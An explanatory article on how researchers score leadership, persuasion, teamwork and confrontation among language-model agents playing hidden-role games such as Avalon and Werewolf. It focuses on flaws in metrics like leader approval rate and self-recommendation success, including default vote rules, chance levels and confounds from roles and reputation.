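# Measuring leadership, persuasion, teamwork and confrontation among language models playing games

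## Hidden-role games and the social behaviours scored in them

In a hidden-role game, also known as a social deduction game, players have secret roles on opposing sides and use talk, votes and events to work out who is on which side. Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student in Moscow, created the best-known one, Mafia, in 1986. Werewolf is the same game with a different theme. Avalon and Secret Hitler are newer and rely more on formal procedures, such as team proposals and elections. Since 2023, several research groups have had large language models (text-generating systems such as ChatGPT) play these games and scored their play for leadership, persuasion, teamwork and confrontation.

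Hidden-role games are suited to measuring social behaviour because most of the play is conversation. In February 2026 Google DeepMind and Kaggle added Werewolf to Game Arena, a public platform where AI models compete. Kelly (2026), in *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena*, describes Werewolf as the platform's first team game played entirely in natural language, and as a test of communication, negotiation and coping with ambiguity.

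The type of game determines what a researcher can count. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) sorts hidden-role games by how secret information leaks. This happens through accusations, votes and deaths in Werewolf, through team proposals and missions in Avalon, and through questions and clues in a third family of games. Researchers can therefore get a long record of who backed which team in Avalon, and a record of who wanted to eliminate whom in Werewolf.

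### Avalon with six players

An earlier study of agents playing Werewolf looked at leadership, teamwork and confrontation. Lan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *LLM-Based Agent Society Investigation*, added persuasion and examined all four behaviours in Avalon. They preferred Avalon to Werewolf because nobody drops out, so every player keeps talking and voting until the end. Their version has four good players and two evil ones, and each role has its own private knowledge.

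| Role | Side | What the player knows at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Merlin | Good | Which two players are evil, but not which of them is Morgana and which the Assassin |
| Percival | Good | Which two players are Merlin and Morgana, but not which is which |
| Loyal Servant (two players) | Good | Only their own role |
| Morgana | Evil | Who the Assassin is |
| Assassin | Evil | Who Morgana is |

Percival is in an awkward position because one of the two names belongs to the best-informed ally and the other to an enemy who can pose as that ally. Merlin's position is even harder, because the evil side can also win by identifying Merlin. Merlin knows enough to steer the good side to victory but must do so discreetly.

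A game lasts three to five rounds, each with one quest. Players take turns as leader. The leader hosts a discussion about which two or three players should go on the quest, and then all six vote publicly on the proposed team. The team needs a majority, or at least four votes, to go ahead. A tie counts as a rejection, as it does in the board game described in Dized's online rules guide, *The Resistance*. After a rejection, the next player becomes leader, and the group discusses and votes again.

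Rule sets differ on what happens when the group keeps rejecting proposed teams. Lan and colleagues allow five cycles of discussion and voting in a round, after which the leader chooses the team. Under Dized's rules, evil wins after five failed votes in a row. In Ellawela's *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories* (2026), whose agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, the fifth proposal passed automatically. Anyone counting votes needs to know which rule applied. Where five rejections lose the game for the good side, a good player has a strong reason to approve even a dubious team on the fifth vote, so that approval is not evidence of confidence in the leader.

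Once the group has approved a team, each team member secretly submits a card. Good players must submit success, evil players may submit success or failure, and a single failure card makes the quest fail. A failed quest proves that at least one evil player was on the team but doesn't reveal who. A successful quest doesn't prove that everyone on the team is good, since an evil player may submit success in the early rounds to earn trust.

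Good wins the game after three successful quests and evil wins after three failed ones, subject to the Assassin's guess at who Merlin is. Lan and colleagues are inconsistent about when that guess happens. Their description of the game places it at the end, but the rules in the agents' prompt let the Assassin guess after any round, winning at once if right and revealing the Assassin's identity if wrong. A researcher repeating the study would have to pick one version. The choice matters most for Merlin, who takes a greater risk by speaking up if the Assassin can guess after any round.

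### Werewolf and the Sheriff

Werewolf sets a small group of werewolves, who know one another, against a larger group of villagers who don't know who the werewolves are. At night the werewolves choose someone to kill. By day the survivors learn who died, discuss, and vote to eliminate a suspect. The village wins when no werewolf is left, and the werewolves win once they equal the other players in number. Most versions give a few villagers special powers. *Helmsman of the Masses?* (Du and Zhang, 2024) uses a seven-player game in which two Werewolves play against three Villagers, a Seer who checks one player's role each night, and a Guard who protects one player each night.

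Du and Zhang also include the Sheriff, an office that a player holds in addition to a secret role, so even a Werewolf can be Sheriff. The players elect the Sheriff on the first day. The Sheriff then sets the speaking order, speaks last, sums up the discussion and recommends how to vote. Du and Zhang consider this a better model of leadership than Avalon's rotating leader, who takes office whether or not anyone trusts them. This argument is weaker for their main simulations, in which they skipped the election and had the moderator always appoint the model under test as Sheriff.

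### How a language model plays

A language model takes in text and produces text. To play a game, it needs prompts, a memory and code that turns its answers into moves. Researchers call this whole system an agent.

In Lan and colleagues' system, the prompt contains the rules, the name of the role, what that role knows, the goal and an opening strategy. Morgana's opening strategy is always to pretend to be a loyal servant, recommend itself for quests and make them fail. If Morgana then volunteers for every quest, the experimenters' instruction is at least part of the reason.

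Memory is a practical problem because a long game can produce more text than a model can read at once. Lan and colleagues keep the current round's messages in full and have the model summarize earlier rounds. Du and Zhang separate facts, such as the moderator's announcements and the agent's own actions, from other players' statements. Before each move, the agent guesses every other player's role and gives a confidence level. The program converts these into a reliability rating, which it uses to file each player's statements under "might be true" or "might be false". Ellawela's agents also carry notes from one game into the next.

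The agent then reasons in private and speaks in public. Lan and colleagues split this into stages in which the agent analyses the other players, makes a plan, chooses an action and writes a reply of no more than 100 words. *WOLF* (Agarwal, Rana and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a simpler arrangement, a private scratchpad. A Werewolf writes in its scratchpad that Emma is defending it and is probably a Villager, while publicly calling Raj's hesitation suspicious. The other players see only the public message, but the experimenter can read both. However, the model wrote the scratchpad on request, and it may not be a complete account of what produced the move.

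The last step is parsing, in which the program extracts a move from the text. Du and Zhang list the legal options in the prompt and ask for answers in JSON, a structured format with labelled fields. Lan and colleagues let their agents answer in ordinary prose, then use a language model to extract the player numbers or the yes or no. If the answer is unclear, a default rule applies. In Lan and colleagues' program, an unclear vote on a team counts as approval and an unclear quest card counts as failure. If an agent names too many players, the program shortens the list. If it names too few, the host repeats the question, and after several failed attempts the program picks at random. These rules keep the game going, but they also mean that the log contains some votes and choices that no agent made.

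### What researchers mean by the four behaviours

The four terms come from everyday language, and studies use them with varying strictness.

Lan and colleagues define leadership as guiding the discussion about a quest team and building trust among the players. Du and Zhang borrow the sociological term "opinion leader" for someone who noticeably affects a group's beliefs and behaviour. They look at whether the other players find the leader more trustworthy than average and whether they change their decisions to match the leader's.

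Persuasion is the use of words to get other players to believe a claim, trust a judgement or support a decision. Zhang and colleagues study it under the name of social influence, and a message earns credit only if it causes other players to act differently, however well written it is. They distinguish this from social reading, the ability to infer hidden roles from what others say and do. For example, a Loyal Servant who correctly identifies both evil players but convinces nobody is good at social reading but poor at persuasion.

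Teamwork means working with allies towards the side's goal, which in these games includes finding out who the allies are. Confrontation means open conflict, such as accusing a player or disputing a claim. Lan and colleagues measured both more narrowly, counting an expression of trust in another player as teamwork and an expression of distrust as confrontation, with ambivalence as a third possibility. This makes the two behaviours opposites, although in ordinary life and in Avalon a single act can be both. If Morgana publicly accuses the Assassin, her ally, in order to look innocent, her message is confrontational but may also be the best teamwork in the game.

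### Four kinds of evidence

Every score of these behaviours rests on recorded actions, labels on messages, privately stated beliefs or game results, and many studies mix them.

Recorded actions are the votes, team proposals, quest cards and night kills in the game log. Except where a default rule filled in a move, there is little doubt about what a player did, but the reasons are much more open to dispute. A player may vote for a leader's team because they trust the leader, because they like the people on the team, or because they are evil and a partner is on it.

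Labels describe what a message does, such as express trust or make an accusation. Since a set of games contains thousands of messages, researchers usually have a language model, called a model judge, read and label each one. Lan and colleagues used ChatGPT. In WOLF, the players label the statements themselves. After each statement, the speaker privately reports whether it was deceptive, and the other players record whether they think it was. Unlike votes, labels describe the content of the conversation, but they add a second judgement that can be wrong.

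To measure stated beliefs, the experimenter interrupts the game and questions one player in private. In *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ask a village-side player to rate the accuser and the accused on a scale from -3 (strongly village) to +3 (strongly wolf), and after the accusation ask how far each judgement has moved. This can reveal a change of mind that never shows up in a vote, but the player may also go on to vote without regard to the answer it gave.

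Game results are the easiest evidence to collect but the hardest to interpret. Yang and colleagues object that a win rate gives little insight into the communication behind a win. Zhang and colleagues object that a single result at the end of a long game combines the effects of role inference, conversation, voting and other players' reactions. In Avalon, all four good players share a win, including any who contributed nothing. They also share a loss if the Assassin identifies Merlin after three successful quests, however well their leaders performed.

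### Known roles, unreliable words

The program assigns the roles in a hidden-role game, so researchers have a record of the truth, which they rarely have when studying real conversations. They can check whether a suspicion was correct, whether a player who claimed to be a Loyal Servant was one, and whether a group that agreed on a team chose the right people. Ellawela says this known truth is why Avalon allows precise measurement of how well agents detect deception.

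The same secrecy makes the messages hard to interpret. In one exchange that Lan and colleagues reproduce, Morgana introduces itself as a loyal servant and recommends players 3 and 4 for the first quest. A reader without the role list would take this for a cooperative message. The researcher needs to know what the speaker knew at that moment as well as what was true, because an accusation against Percival is a mistake if it comes from a Loyal Servant but probably a lie if Morgana makes it in the same words.

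Differences in what players know also affect how high a score must be to show a behaviour. The chance level of a metric is the score a player would get if the behaviour were absent. For example, skill at working out who is evil can be measured by the share of a player's accusations that land on an evil player. A Loyal Servant who accuses at random chooses among five others, two of whom are evil, and so scores 40 per cent on average. A servant who scores 45 per cent has therefore shown very little skill. Merlin can score 100 per cent by repeating what the game revealed at the start, so even a perfect score is no evidence that Merlin has this skill.

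## Leader approval rate: counting votes for a leader's team

Avalon players vote in public on every team that a leader proposes. Leader approval rate is the share of all votes on a leader's teams that are in favour. It is one of the easiest measures of leadership to calculate in these games, because it requires only the votes in the game log and not the discussion. However, researchers can count the votes in several ways, and players may approve a team for reasons that have little to do with its leader.

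### The original study

Lan and colleagues introduced the metric for their six-player games. Every agent ran on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that is now several generations old. Agents of the team's own design played against baseline agents, whose design the team had adapted to Avalon from an existing one for Werewolf, in two sets of ten consecutive games. The new agents played all four good roles against a baseline Morgana and Assassin in one set, and the evil side in the other.

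The agents also learned between games. After each game, an agent saw everyone's true role and a summary of the play, wrote three suggestions for its own role, and used them to write a strategy of at most two sentences for the next game. It also noted the strategies the other roles had used. The agents' strategies could therefore change over a set of games. An earlier version of the paper, from October 2023, reports two series of twenty games in which the results changed over time. On the evil side, the new agents won all of the first five games but only five of the next ten. Lan and colleagues suspected that the baseline agents, which also learned from past games, were catching up.

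The new agents averaged a leader approval rate of over 80 per cent in good roles, which Lan and colleagues took as a sign of strong leadership. In the earlier version, evil leaders also scored very high, and the authors added that the agents' tendency to agree with others might have contributed. The later version's discussion of leadership omits this caveat, which matters a great deal for interpreting the result.

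The rates for individual roles are based on few teams. A set of ten games, each lasting three to five rounds, has 30 to 50 rounds. If most teams passed at the first attempt, each player led only about five to eight times in a set, and one unpopular team could change a role's score by several points.

### Which votes to count

Suppose a leader proposes three teams in six-player games, and the teams receive 4, 2 and 5 approvals. The leader's approval rate is 11 out of 18 votes, or 61 per cent. But the leader is one of the six voters and will normally vote for its own team. Without the leader's own three approvals, the rate is 8 out of 15, or 53 per cent.

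Lan and colleagues' paper does not make entirely clear which of these figures they calculated. The later version divides approvals by "total leader votes". The earlier version divides them by all votes cast while the agent is leader, which suggests dividing by 18 in the example, but then describes the result as the consensus among the other players, which suggests dividing by 15.

If a leader always approves its own team and the other five players approve it at rate *r*, the approval rate among all six is (1 + 5*r*)/6. A leader whom nobody else supports still scores 17 per cent, and a leader with 76 per cent approval from the others scores 80 per cent. Including the leader's vote raises the scores of unpopular leaders most, which makes good and bad leaders look more alike than they are.

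A researcher also has to decide whether to count votes or teams. A team needs four approvals to pass, so two of the three teams in the example passed, an approval rate of 67 per cent. The share of teams approved better measures what a leader achieved in the game, while the share of votes shows how close each decision was.

Rejected teams also affect the total. A round adds six votes to the log if the first team passes, and 30 if four teams fail before the fifth passes. A rate pooled over all leaders therefore gives more weight to the rounds in which the players disagreed most. If the leader chooses a team without approval after five failed attempts, that team should not count as approved.

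### Unclear votes

In Lan and colleagues' study, a language model read each vote and returned "true" for obvious agreement, "false" for obvious disagreement, or "none" if the answer was irrelevant or showed no clear attitude. Every "none" counted as an approval, which could only raise leader approval rates.

Lan and colleagues do not say how many votes this affected, but they do report a valid response rate, the share of responses that met the task's requirements. GPT-3.5 averaged 85.0 per cent, ranging from 81.7 per cent for Loyal Servants to 89.7 per cent for Morgana. These figures cover discussion, team selection and voting together, so the share of unclear votes may have been higher or lower than these rates suggest.

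Still, the average can illustrate the size of the problem. If 15 of every 100 votes were unclear and the program counted them all as approvals, a reported rate of 80 per cent would include 65 real approvals. Those would be 76 per cent of the 85 readable votes. In general, if a share *v* of votes is readable and agents approve in a share *a* of those, the reported rate is *va* + (1 − *v*).

Because the formula counts unreadable votes as approvals, it inflates the approval rate more for models that produce more of them, which distorts comparisons between models. Lan and colleagues also tried their agents on LLaMA 2, a weaker model from Meta, and found only 59.9 per cent of its responses valid. If two groups of voters each approved exactly half the time when their votes were readable, the reported rate would be 58 per cent with GPT-3.5's average share of valid responses and 70 per cent with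 LLaMA 2's, so the group that was worse at following instructions would appear to have better leaders.

Dropping the unclear votes afterwards corrects the score but doesn't undo their effect on the game. Under this default rule, a team with three clear approvals and one unclear vote passes, although it should have failed because it needed four approvals. Everything that follows, including the quest result and the suspicions it creates, then depends on a vote that no agent cast. It is safer to ask the agent again and, if the second answer is also unclear, to record an abstention.

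Later systems make unclear votes less common by restricting the form of the answer. Ellawela requires a JSON object with "approve" or "reject" in one field and a brief reason in another. The problem remains for small models. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) tested ten models in 22 social games and recorded how often the game program could not use a model's answer as written. Excluding one card-trading game that caused most of the errors, the share of unusable answers ranged from 0.05 per cent for the best model to 5.9 per cent for the worst.

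In *Cooperation on the Fly*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2023) asked Avalon agents for their reasoning and their vote together, and found that GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2 sometimes voted against their own reasoning. A format check would not catch this, because the votes are still readable. A researcher who keeps the full answers can at least read a sample and estimate how often it happens.

Once the program has recorded each vote as a yes or a no, ordinary code can add them up exactly. In the earlier version of their study, Lan and colleagues instead had ChatGPT count the votes, which could have added errors.

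### Who is voting

When Lan and colleagues' new agents played the good side, four of the six voters used the new design, so a good leader faced three other voters of its own design and two baseline voters. When the baseline agents played the good side, a good leader faced three other baseline voters and two new ones. The two approval rates therefore come from different mixes of voters. If the new design made agents more agreeable, its good leaders would get higher approval rates without leading any better.

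Results from He and colleagues show how much a leader's approval rate can depend on who is voting. One of their games is Resistance, on which Avalon is based, with three Resistance players against two hidden Spies and no Merlin. One model plays all three Resistance players, and another plays both Spies. The researchers recorded how often each model approved teams with and without a Spy when voting on the Resistance side, and how often it put a Spy on the team when it was leader.

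| Model on the Resistance side | Approves teams with a Spy | Approves teams without a Spy | Own proposed teams that include a Spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 73% | 96% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 93% | 46% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97% | 99% | 80% |
| Gemma3-4B | 99% | 78% | 69% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77% | 76% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 22% | 7% | 78% |

A leader who picked teams at random would include a Spy 79 per cent of the time, so Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-3B were no better than chance at choosing teams. But a Qwen3-32B leader typically gets nearly every vote from its own side, while a Qwen2.5-3B leader gets very few. Since the teams are about equally bad, the difference in approval comes from the voters.

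The table also shows why a high approval rate means more with some voters than with others. GPT-5-mini was 23 percentage points more likely to approve a team without a Spy than one with a Spy, so its vote carried some information about the team. Qwen3-32B's vote carried almost none, and Gemma3-4B was more likely to approve a team with a Spy.

These figures also include leaders' votes on their own teams. He et al. analysed 3,795 Resistance votes on 1,265 teams, exactly three per team, so the leader's vote must be among them whenever a Resistance player led. Subtracting one approval per team would not correct for this, because Qwen2.5-3B approved so few teams without a Spy that its leaders must often have voted against teams they had just proposed. Excluding leaders' votes accurately requires a log that shows how each leader voted.

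### Votes from the evil side

Evil players have their own reasons for approving a team. *AVALONBENCH* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023) tested language models against bots that follow fixed rules. The evil bots approve any team with at least one evil member and reject all others.

Two evil players who vote this way would distort approval rates in a six-player game. If a good leader proposes a team of only good players, and all four good players approve while the two evil players reject it, the leader scores 4 out of 6, or 67 per cent. If the leader instead proposes a team that includes an evil player, and the other three good players reject it, the leader and the two evil players still approve, so the score is 3 out of 6, or 50 per cent. The all-good team scores only 17 percentage points more than the team that every other good player rejected.

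Language models playing evil roles are less predictable than the bots. They may approve a good team to look innocent, or reject a partner's team to hide the connection. Such votes are weak evidence of how well a good player leads. For an evil leader, the votes worth counting are good players' approvals of a team with an evil member, because the leader has to win these by deception.

Good players also sometimes vote for reasons other than the leader's judgement. A Loyal Servant knows for certain only that it is good itself. At the start of a game, Light and colleagues' rule-based Servant therefore approves only teams that include it, since those are the least likely to contain an evil player. If language models reason similarly, a leader will get more approvals on three-member quests than on two-member quests because more voters are on the team. Approval rates from different quests are comparable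 only if the analysis accounts for team size.

The consequences of rejecting teams also affect a leader's approval rate. In *InMind* (2025), a study of individual reasoning styles, evil wins after five failed votes in a row, whereas in Light and colleagues' version the fifth team goes ahead without a vote. The same leader could score higher under *InMind*'s rules.

### Approving a team and following a leader

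Following a leader means doing something because the leader wants it. A player can approve a team without following anyone, because the team already looked good. Shi and colleagues give an example from a seven-player game between GPT-4 agents. In the fifth round, player 3 names four players for the quest and offers no argument. The first two players to speak agree at once because members of the team had been on successful quests, and the rest then agree too. If all seven voted as they spoke, player 3 would score 100 per cent. But their reasons were mainly about the team's record, so another leader might have won the same support by naming the same four players.

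An approval rate would count all votes for a leader's team equally, even when players support it for different reasons. In a five-player game described by Light and colleagues, the leader is the Assassin and proposes a team of itself and two Servants. All four other players endorse the team. The two Servants do so in the same words, so one may only be repeating the other. An evil ally, who wants the quest to fail, calls the team a good choice for Evil, which gives away its own side. Merlin knows that the leader is evil but says that the proposal "seems reasonable". Light and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to stay hidden while hinting at doubt.

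A leader can also win approval by following the group. In Lan and colleagues' games, the group discusses candidates before the vote, so a leader can wait to hear which players are popular and then propose them. Light and colleagues note that accommodating other players' preferences is usually key to getting a team approved. A leader that always did this would have a very high approval rate without changing anyone's mind. This may be useful leadership in a group that needs to agree quickly, but it differs from guiding the discussion, which Lan and colleagues set out to measure.

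Lan and colleagues note that the baseline agents could earn high approval by proposing good players and still win few games. They do not explain how, but the rules allow two possibilities. An evil leader who proposes only good players will easily win approval, but the quest will succeed and bring the good side closer to victory, so the leader's approval rate rises because of a move that hurt its own side. A good leader can propose good players and still lose, either because other leaders get evil players onto later teams or because the Assassin identifies Merlin. That leader did its job, so the result of the game is a poor measure of its leadership.

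### How to report approval

A more informative report begins with a record of every vote. Each record should include the vote, the leader, the team members, the voter's role and model, the number of earlier rejections in that round, and the original text of the answer. The program has access to all the roles, so it can also record whether the team was clean, meaning that it had no evil member. The researcher can then exclude the leader's vote and group the rest by the voter's side and whether the team was clean.

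The three votes from the earlier example could break down as follows if the leader was a Loyal Servant each time.

| Proposed team | Approvals from the other good players | Approvals from evil players | Approvals including the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| First team, clean | 3 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 4 of 6 |
| Second team, clean | 1 of 3 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 6 |
| Third team, one evil member | 2 of 3 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 6 |

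The third team has the highest approval and is the worst choice for the leader's side. The other good players approved clean teams in 4 of 6 votes and the team with an evil member in 2 of 3, 67 per cent in both cases. The single figure of 61 per cent does not show either result. Three teams are far too few to judge a leader, but if the same pattern held over hundreds of votes, it would suggest that good players backed this leader whether or not the choice was sound.

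Researchers should count unclear votes separately. They can then give a range by treating all the unclear votes first as rejections and then as approvals. In the illustration with 15 unclear votes in 100, the reported 80 per cent would become a range of 65 to 80 per cent. If two leaders' ranges overlap, the unclear votes alone could account for the difference between them.

Evaluations should also score the quality of the leader's choices separately. Shi and colleagues use team selection accuracy, the share of good leaders' teams that go on to complete a successful quest. In their games, a single evil player cannot make the fourth or fifth quest fail, so this measure can count teams that are not clean, meaning free of evil players. Counting clean teams avoids the problem, as long as the report also gives the chance level. In Lan and colleagues' six-player game, a Loyal Servant who includes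 itself and picks the others at random will choose a clean team 60 per cent of the time for a two-player quest and 30 per cent for a three-player quest. Merlin can choose a clean team every time, so its results should not be averaged with a Servant's.

None of these breakdowns shows whether the leader's argument changed any votes. To measure that, a researcher can save the game just before the leader speaks and continue it in two ways. In one, the leader argues for the team as usual. In the other, the program announces the same team in a fixed, neutral sentence. If 60 per cent of the other players approve after the announcement and 80 per cent after the argument, the argument raised approval by 20 percentage points. Each version needs several runs, because a model's vote can vary between runs even when nothing else changes.

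Zhang and colleagues use a similar comparison in Avalon. The other players first vote on a proposed team without hearing from the agent under study, then read one message from it and vote again. Their "follow shift" measure is the change in the share of players who vote the way the agent wants. It also works when the agent wants a team rejected, whereas an approval rate would count that rejection as a failure. The Sheriff metrics for Werewolf also compare decisions before and after a speech.

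Removing all discussion is a cruder test. Shi et al. ran 30 games in which GPT-4 agents discussed each proposed team and 30 in which they voted immediately. Good leaders chose successful teams 64 per cent of the time with discussion and 69 per cent without it, and the good side won about half the games either way. But they did not report approval rates, so we cannot tell whether discussion won leaders any votes. He et al. came closer to a controlled comparison by replaying Resistance with the same models, seats and roles but no discussion. The Spies' win rate rose from 59 to 70 per cent, so discussion helped the Resistance, but the test could not separate the leader's contribution from everyone else's.

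Discussion also gives voters a chance to think in writing before they decide. He and colleagues tested the effect of this in Werewolf by replacing each discussion turn with a private reasoning turn. The werewolves won 56 per cent of games with discussion, 73 per cent without it, and 69 per cent with private reasoning. Most of the benefit to the villagers therefore came from what other players said. An Avalon test should also separate these effects by giving voters equal room to reason whether or not the leader has argued for the team.

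Another replay can test whether the leader's identity matters. The program announces the same team in the same neutral sentence but names a different player as its proposer. If approval falls when the named player is one the voters distrust, they are responding to the leader as well as to the team. If approval stays the same whoever is named, and the leader's arguments make no difference either, then even an approval rate of 90 per cent measures only how much the voters liked the team.

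## Self-recommendation: proposing oneself and being chosen

Approval rates depend on votes for a whole team. To measure persuasion by individual players, Lan and colleagues used two other rates. The self-recommendation rate is the share of rounds played in which a player proposes itself for the quest team. The self-recommendation success rate is the share of those proposals that end with the player on the team. A player that proposes itself in 20 of 40 rounds and joins the team in 12 of those 20 has a self-recommendation rate of 50 per cent and a success rate of 60 per cent.

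ChatGPT identified the self-recommendations in the logs and judged whether each had succeeded. Judging success doesn't need a language model, since the game program has a list of every team. Identifying self-recommendations does need one, and it can be difficult. In a sample answer from Lan and colleagues, an agent suggests players 1 and 2 for the first quest and writes about both in the third person. If the speaker was player 1, this was a self-recommendation, but a model judge can recognise it only if it is given the speaker's number.

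### Which roles volunteer

In the later version of the study, Loyal Servants and Morgana often recommended themselves, while Merlin, Percival and the Assassin seldom did. Lan and colleagues saw the low rates as caution, especially for Merlin, who has an identity to hide. When Loyal Servants recommended themselves, they were chosen more often than roles that easily attract suspicion. The new agents had higher rates of self-recommendation and of success than the baseline agents, which Lan and colleagues took as a sign of greater persuasive ability.

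Loyal Servants have a reason to volunteer apart from persuasion, because their presence makes a team with no evil players more likely. When the other members are picked at random, a Servant that leaves itself out cuts that chance from 60 to 30 per cent for a two-player quest, and from 30 to 10 per cent for a three-player one. Merlin can name a safe team without being on it, so Merlin's restraint does the good side little harm. Percival's restraint is harder to explain, because Percival also improves the odds by volunteering.

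One failure card is enough to make a quest fail, so the evil players Morgana and the Assassin don't both need a place on the team. One could sensibly volunteer while the other avoids attention, but the two versions of the study differ on which one volunteers. In the earlier version, the Assassin had a high self-recommendation rate and Morgana a low one.

### Did Morgana just follow the prompt?

In the later version, Morgana's opening strategy included an instruction to recommend itself for quests. Its high self-recommendation rate may reflect that instruction rather than a decision that volunteering is a good way to win trust.

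But obedience cannot be the full explanation, because Lan and colleagues printed the same instruction in the earlier version, where Morgana seldom volunteered. The instruction may have changed or disappeared as the agents rewrote their strategies between games. The difference could also be due to chance, since a player that volunteers in a fifth of the rounds over ten games leaves only six to ten cases from which to calculate its success rate.

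Some of the study's other tests give limited evidence of the effect of rewriting. Morgana was on the quest team in 55.5 per cent of rounds when agents could not revise their strategies and 44.1 per cent when they could. This drop would fit an instruction that faded as the agents learned. But the Assassin's figure also fell, from 58.3 to 49.1 per cent, and the opponents' ability to learn changed at the same time. Each figure comes from ten games and counts all places on teams, including any a player got without asking.

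To test this directly, a researcher could turn off learning and run the same games with two versions of Morgana's prompt, one with the instruction to volunteer and one without. The difference between the two self-recommendation rates is the effect of the instruction. A third version could tell Morgana to wait for others to propose it, which would show how far a prompt can raise or lower the rate. If learning stays on, the log should include each agent's exact strategy in each game. The other roles' prompts need the same check, since a comparison between roles is only fair if none of them has been told how often to volunteer. Ellawela, for example, told evil agents to appear trustworthy but gave them no instruction about volunteering.

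### What a player would score by chance

In the sample exchange, the host asks for candidates for a two-player quest. An agent that names two of the six players at random will name itself a third of the time, or half the time if the quest needs three players. These are the chance levels for the self-recommendation rate if each player is asked once per round. If the group rejects a team and discusses the quest again, players get more opportunities to name themselves. An agent with a one-in-three chance of naming itself in each discussion will do so at least once in about 70 per cent of rounds with three discussions. Unless the researcher counts each discussion separately, players will look more eager to join quests in games where the group rejects more teams.

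The success rate has a different problem, because one player, the leader, chooses the team, and leaders often choose themselves. Shi and colleagues give "I choose myself and player 2 for the quest team" as a typical leader's answer, and the leader also picks itself in the diagram Light and colleagues use to explain the game. The table gives each player's chance of a place on a proposed team if the leader picks itself and fills the other places at random.

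| Quest team | Any player, if the leader picks everyone at random | The leader, if it always picks itself | Any other player, if the leader always picks itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 6 players | 33% | 100% | 20% |
| 3 of 6 players | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| 2 of 5 players | 40% | 100% | 25% |
| 3 of 5 players | 60% | 100% | 50% |

A leader that picks itself needs only the group's approval to join the quest. Suppose that 80 per cent of two-player teams pass in a six-player game, regardless of who is on them. The first leader of a round will then end up on the quest 84 per cent of the time. It gets there with its own team 80 per cent of the time, and a later leader chooses it in another 4 per cent. The other five players average 23 per cent each. A success rate that combines rounds as leader with rounds as an ordinary player therefore mostly reflects how often the player was leading when it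 volunteered.

This can produce large differences in success rate between equally persuasive players. Imagine 60 rounds with two-player teams, in which every team passes and every leader takes itself and one random partner. Each player leads 10 rounds. One player volunteers in all 60 rounds and gets a place in 20 of them: the 10 it leads and 10 others. Its success rate is 33 per cent. A second player volunteers in the 10 rounds it leads and in 10 of the other 50. It gets a place in 12 of those 20 rounds, for a success rate of 60 per cent. Both players are on 20 teams in total, and neither persuades anyone, because leaders choose their partners at random.

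The default rules in Lan and colleagues' program also assigned some team places that no player had given. When the program filled a team at random, a player that had volunteered could succeed by luck. If the program shortened overlong lists by cutting from the end, it favoured whoever the leader named first, which may often have been the leader itself.

A fairer success rate counts only rounds that someone else leads, reports two-player and three-player quests separately, and compares rounds in which the player volunteered with rounds in which it didn't. If a player gets a place 45 per cent of the time when it asks and 40 per cent when it stays silent, asking has raised its chances by at most 5 percentage points. The request may not have caused even that increase, because a player may volunteer when it already expects to be chosen. A control replay, which continues from the same point in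 the game without the request, can show whether the request made a difference.

A simpler measure, quest engagement rate, is the share of rounds in which a player is on the team, and it also has to be compared with chance. In the earlier version, the new evil agents averaged 35.2 per cent and the baseline evil agents 20.2 per cent, and Lan and colleagues called the new agents assertive. Random selection would have given any player between 33 and 50 per cent, depending on the mix of two-player and three-player quests, so the new agents were near the bottom of that range. That might still be an achievement against good players trying to keep them out. But the two groups of evil agents faced different opponents, so the gap between them may be partly due to the leaders who chose the teams.

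### Being chosen by others

A player that other leaders choose without being asked has probably earned more trust than one that keeps volunteering. The share of other leaders' teams that include a player is therefore a stronger measure of trust than self-recommendation success. It excludes the places leaders give themselves, and it covers players such as Merlin who rarely ask to join.

Ellawela used a measure of this kind to test whether reputation affects who gets a place. Five GPT-5.1 agents called Alice, Bob, Charlie, Diana and Eve played 50 consecutive games, with three good and two evil roles dealt at random each time. After each game the program revealed all the roles, and every agent wrote a short note about each of the others for use in later games.

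To score reputation, Ellawela counted favourable words such as "trustworthy", "straightforward" and "reliable" in the reflections from the first 20 games. Alice had 76, Diana 63, Charlie 49, Bob 42 and Eve 29. Four other players wrote about each agent after each game, so Alice received almost one favourable word per observation and Eve about one for every three. Ellawela then compared the top two players with the bottom two over games 21 to 50. Alice and Diana together had 150 places on approved teams, 46 per cent more than Bob and Eve, who had 103. Without the places that leaders gave themselves, the difference was 38 per cent.

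The reputation scores come from before the team choices they are supposed to explain, which is a strength of this test. The conversations also contain direct evidence that agents used their memories. Ellawela found 105 references to past games. In game 3, Bob suggested starting with Alice and Diana because both tended to play straightforwardly early on. In game 35, he warned that relying on past games could be a trap if a trusted player had become evil.

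The word count is a rough measure. It includes "solid" and "safe", although neither is on the published list of 15 words for the study's text analysis. Because it matches exact words, it would count "not trustworthy" in a player's favour. Unfavourable words don't reduce the score, so a player whom others call both reliable and suspicious can rank as high as one they call only reliable.

A more serious problem is that the agents wrote their observations after learning everyone's role. Over the 50 games, other agents called Bob "straightforward" 27 times when Bob was good and never when Bob was evil. The counts were 28 and 1 for Alice, and 16 and 1 for Eve. Ellawela concluded that agents form different pictures of the same player in good and evil roles. But an agent that has just read that Bob was good may call Bob straightforward for that reason alone. Collecting the observations before the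 reveal would show whether the agents had noticed any difference in behaviour.

The reputation score partly measures luck with roles, because "straightforward" is a favourable word that goes almost entirely to good players. A player gets a good role in 12 of 20 games on average, but 10 for one player and 14 for another would be quite normal. Alice may have a better reputation than Eve partly because she was dealt more good roles.

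### Reputation or something else?

Roles could also have affected the team choices in games 21 to 50. Good players should get more places than evil ones if the others can tell them apart at all, and Ellawela did not adjust for how often each player was good. Roles probably explain only a small part of the result. With random dealing, the difference between the two pairs in the number of good roles over 30 games has a standard deviation of six, so a difference of 12 would be unusual. Even then, each extra good role would have to add roughly four places to account for the gap of 47, and a game has only three to five missions.

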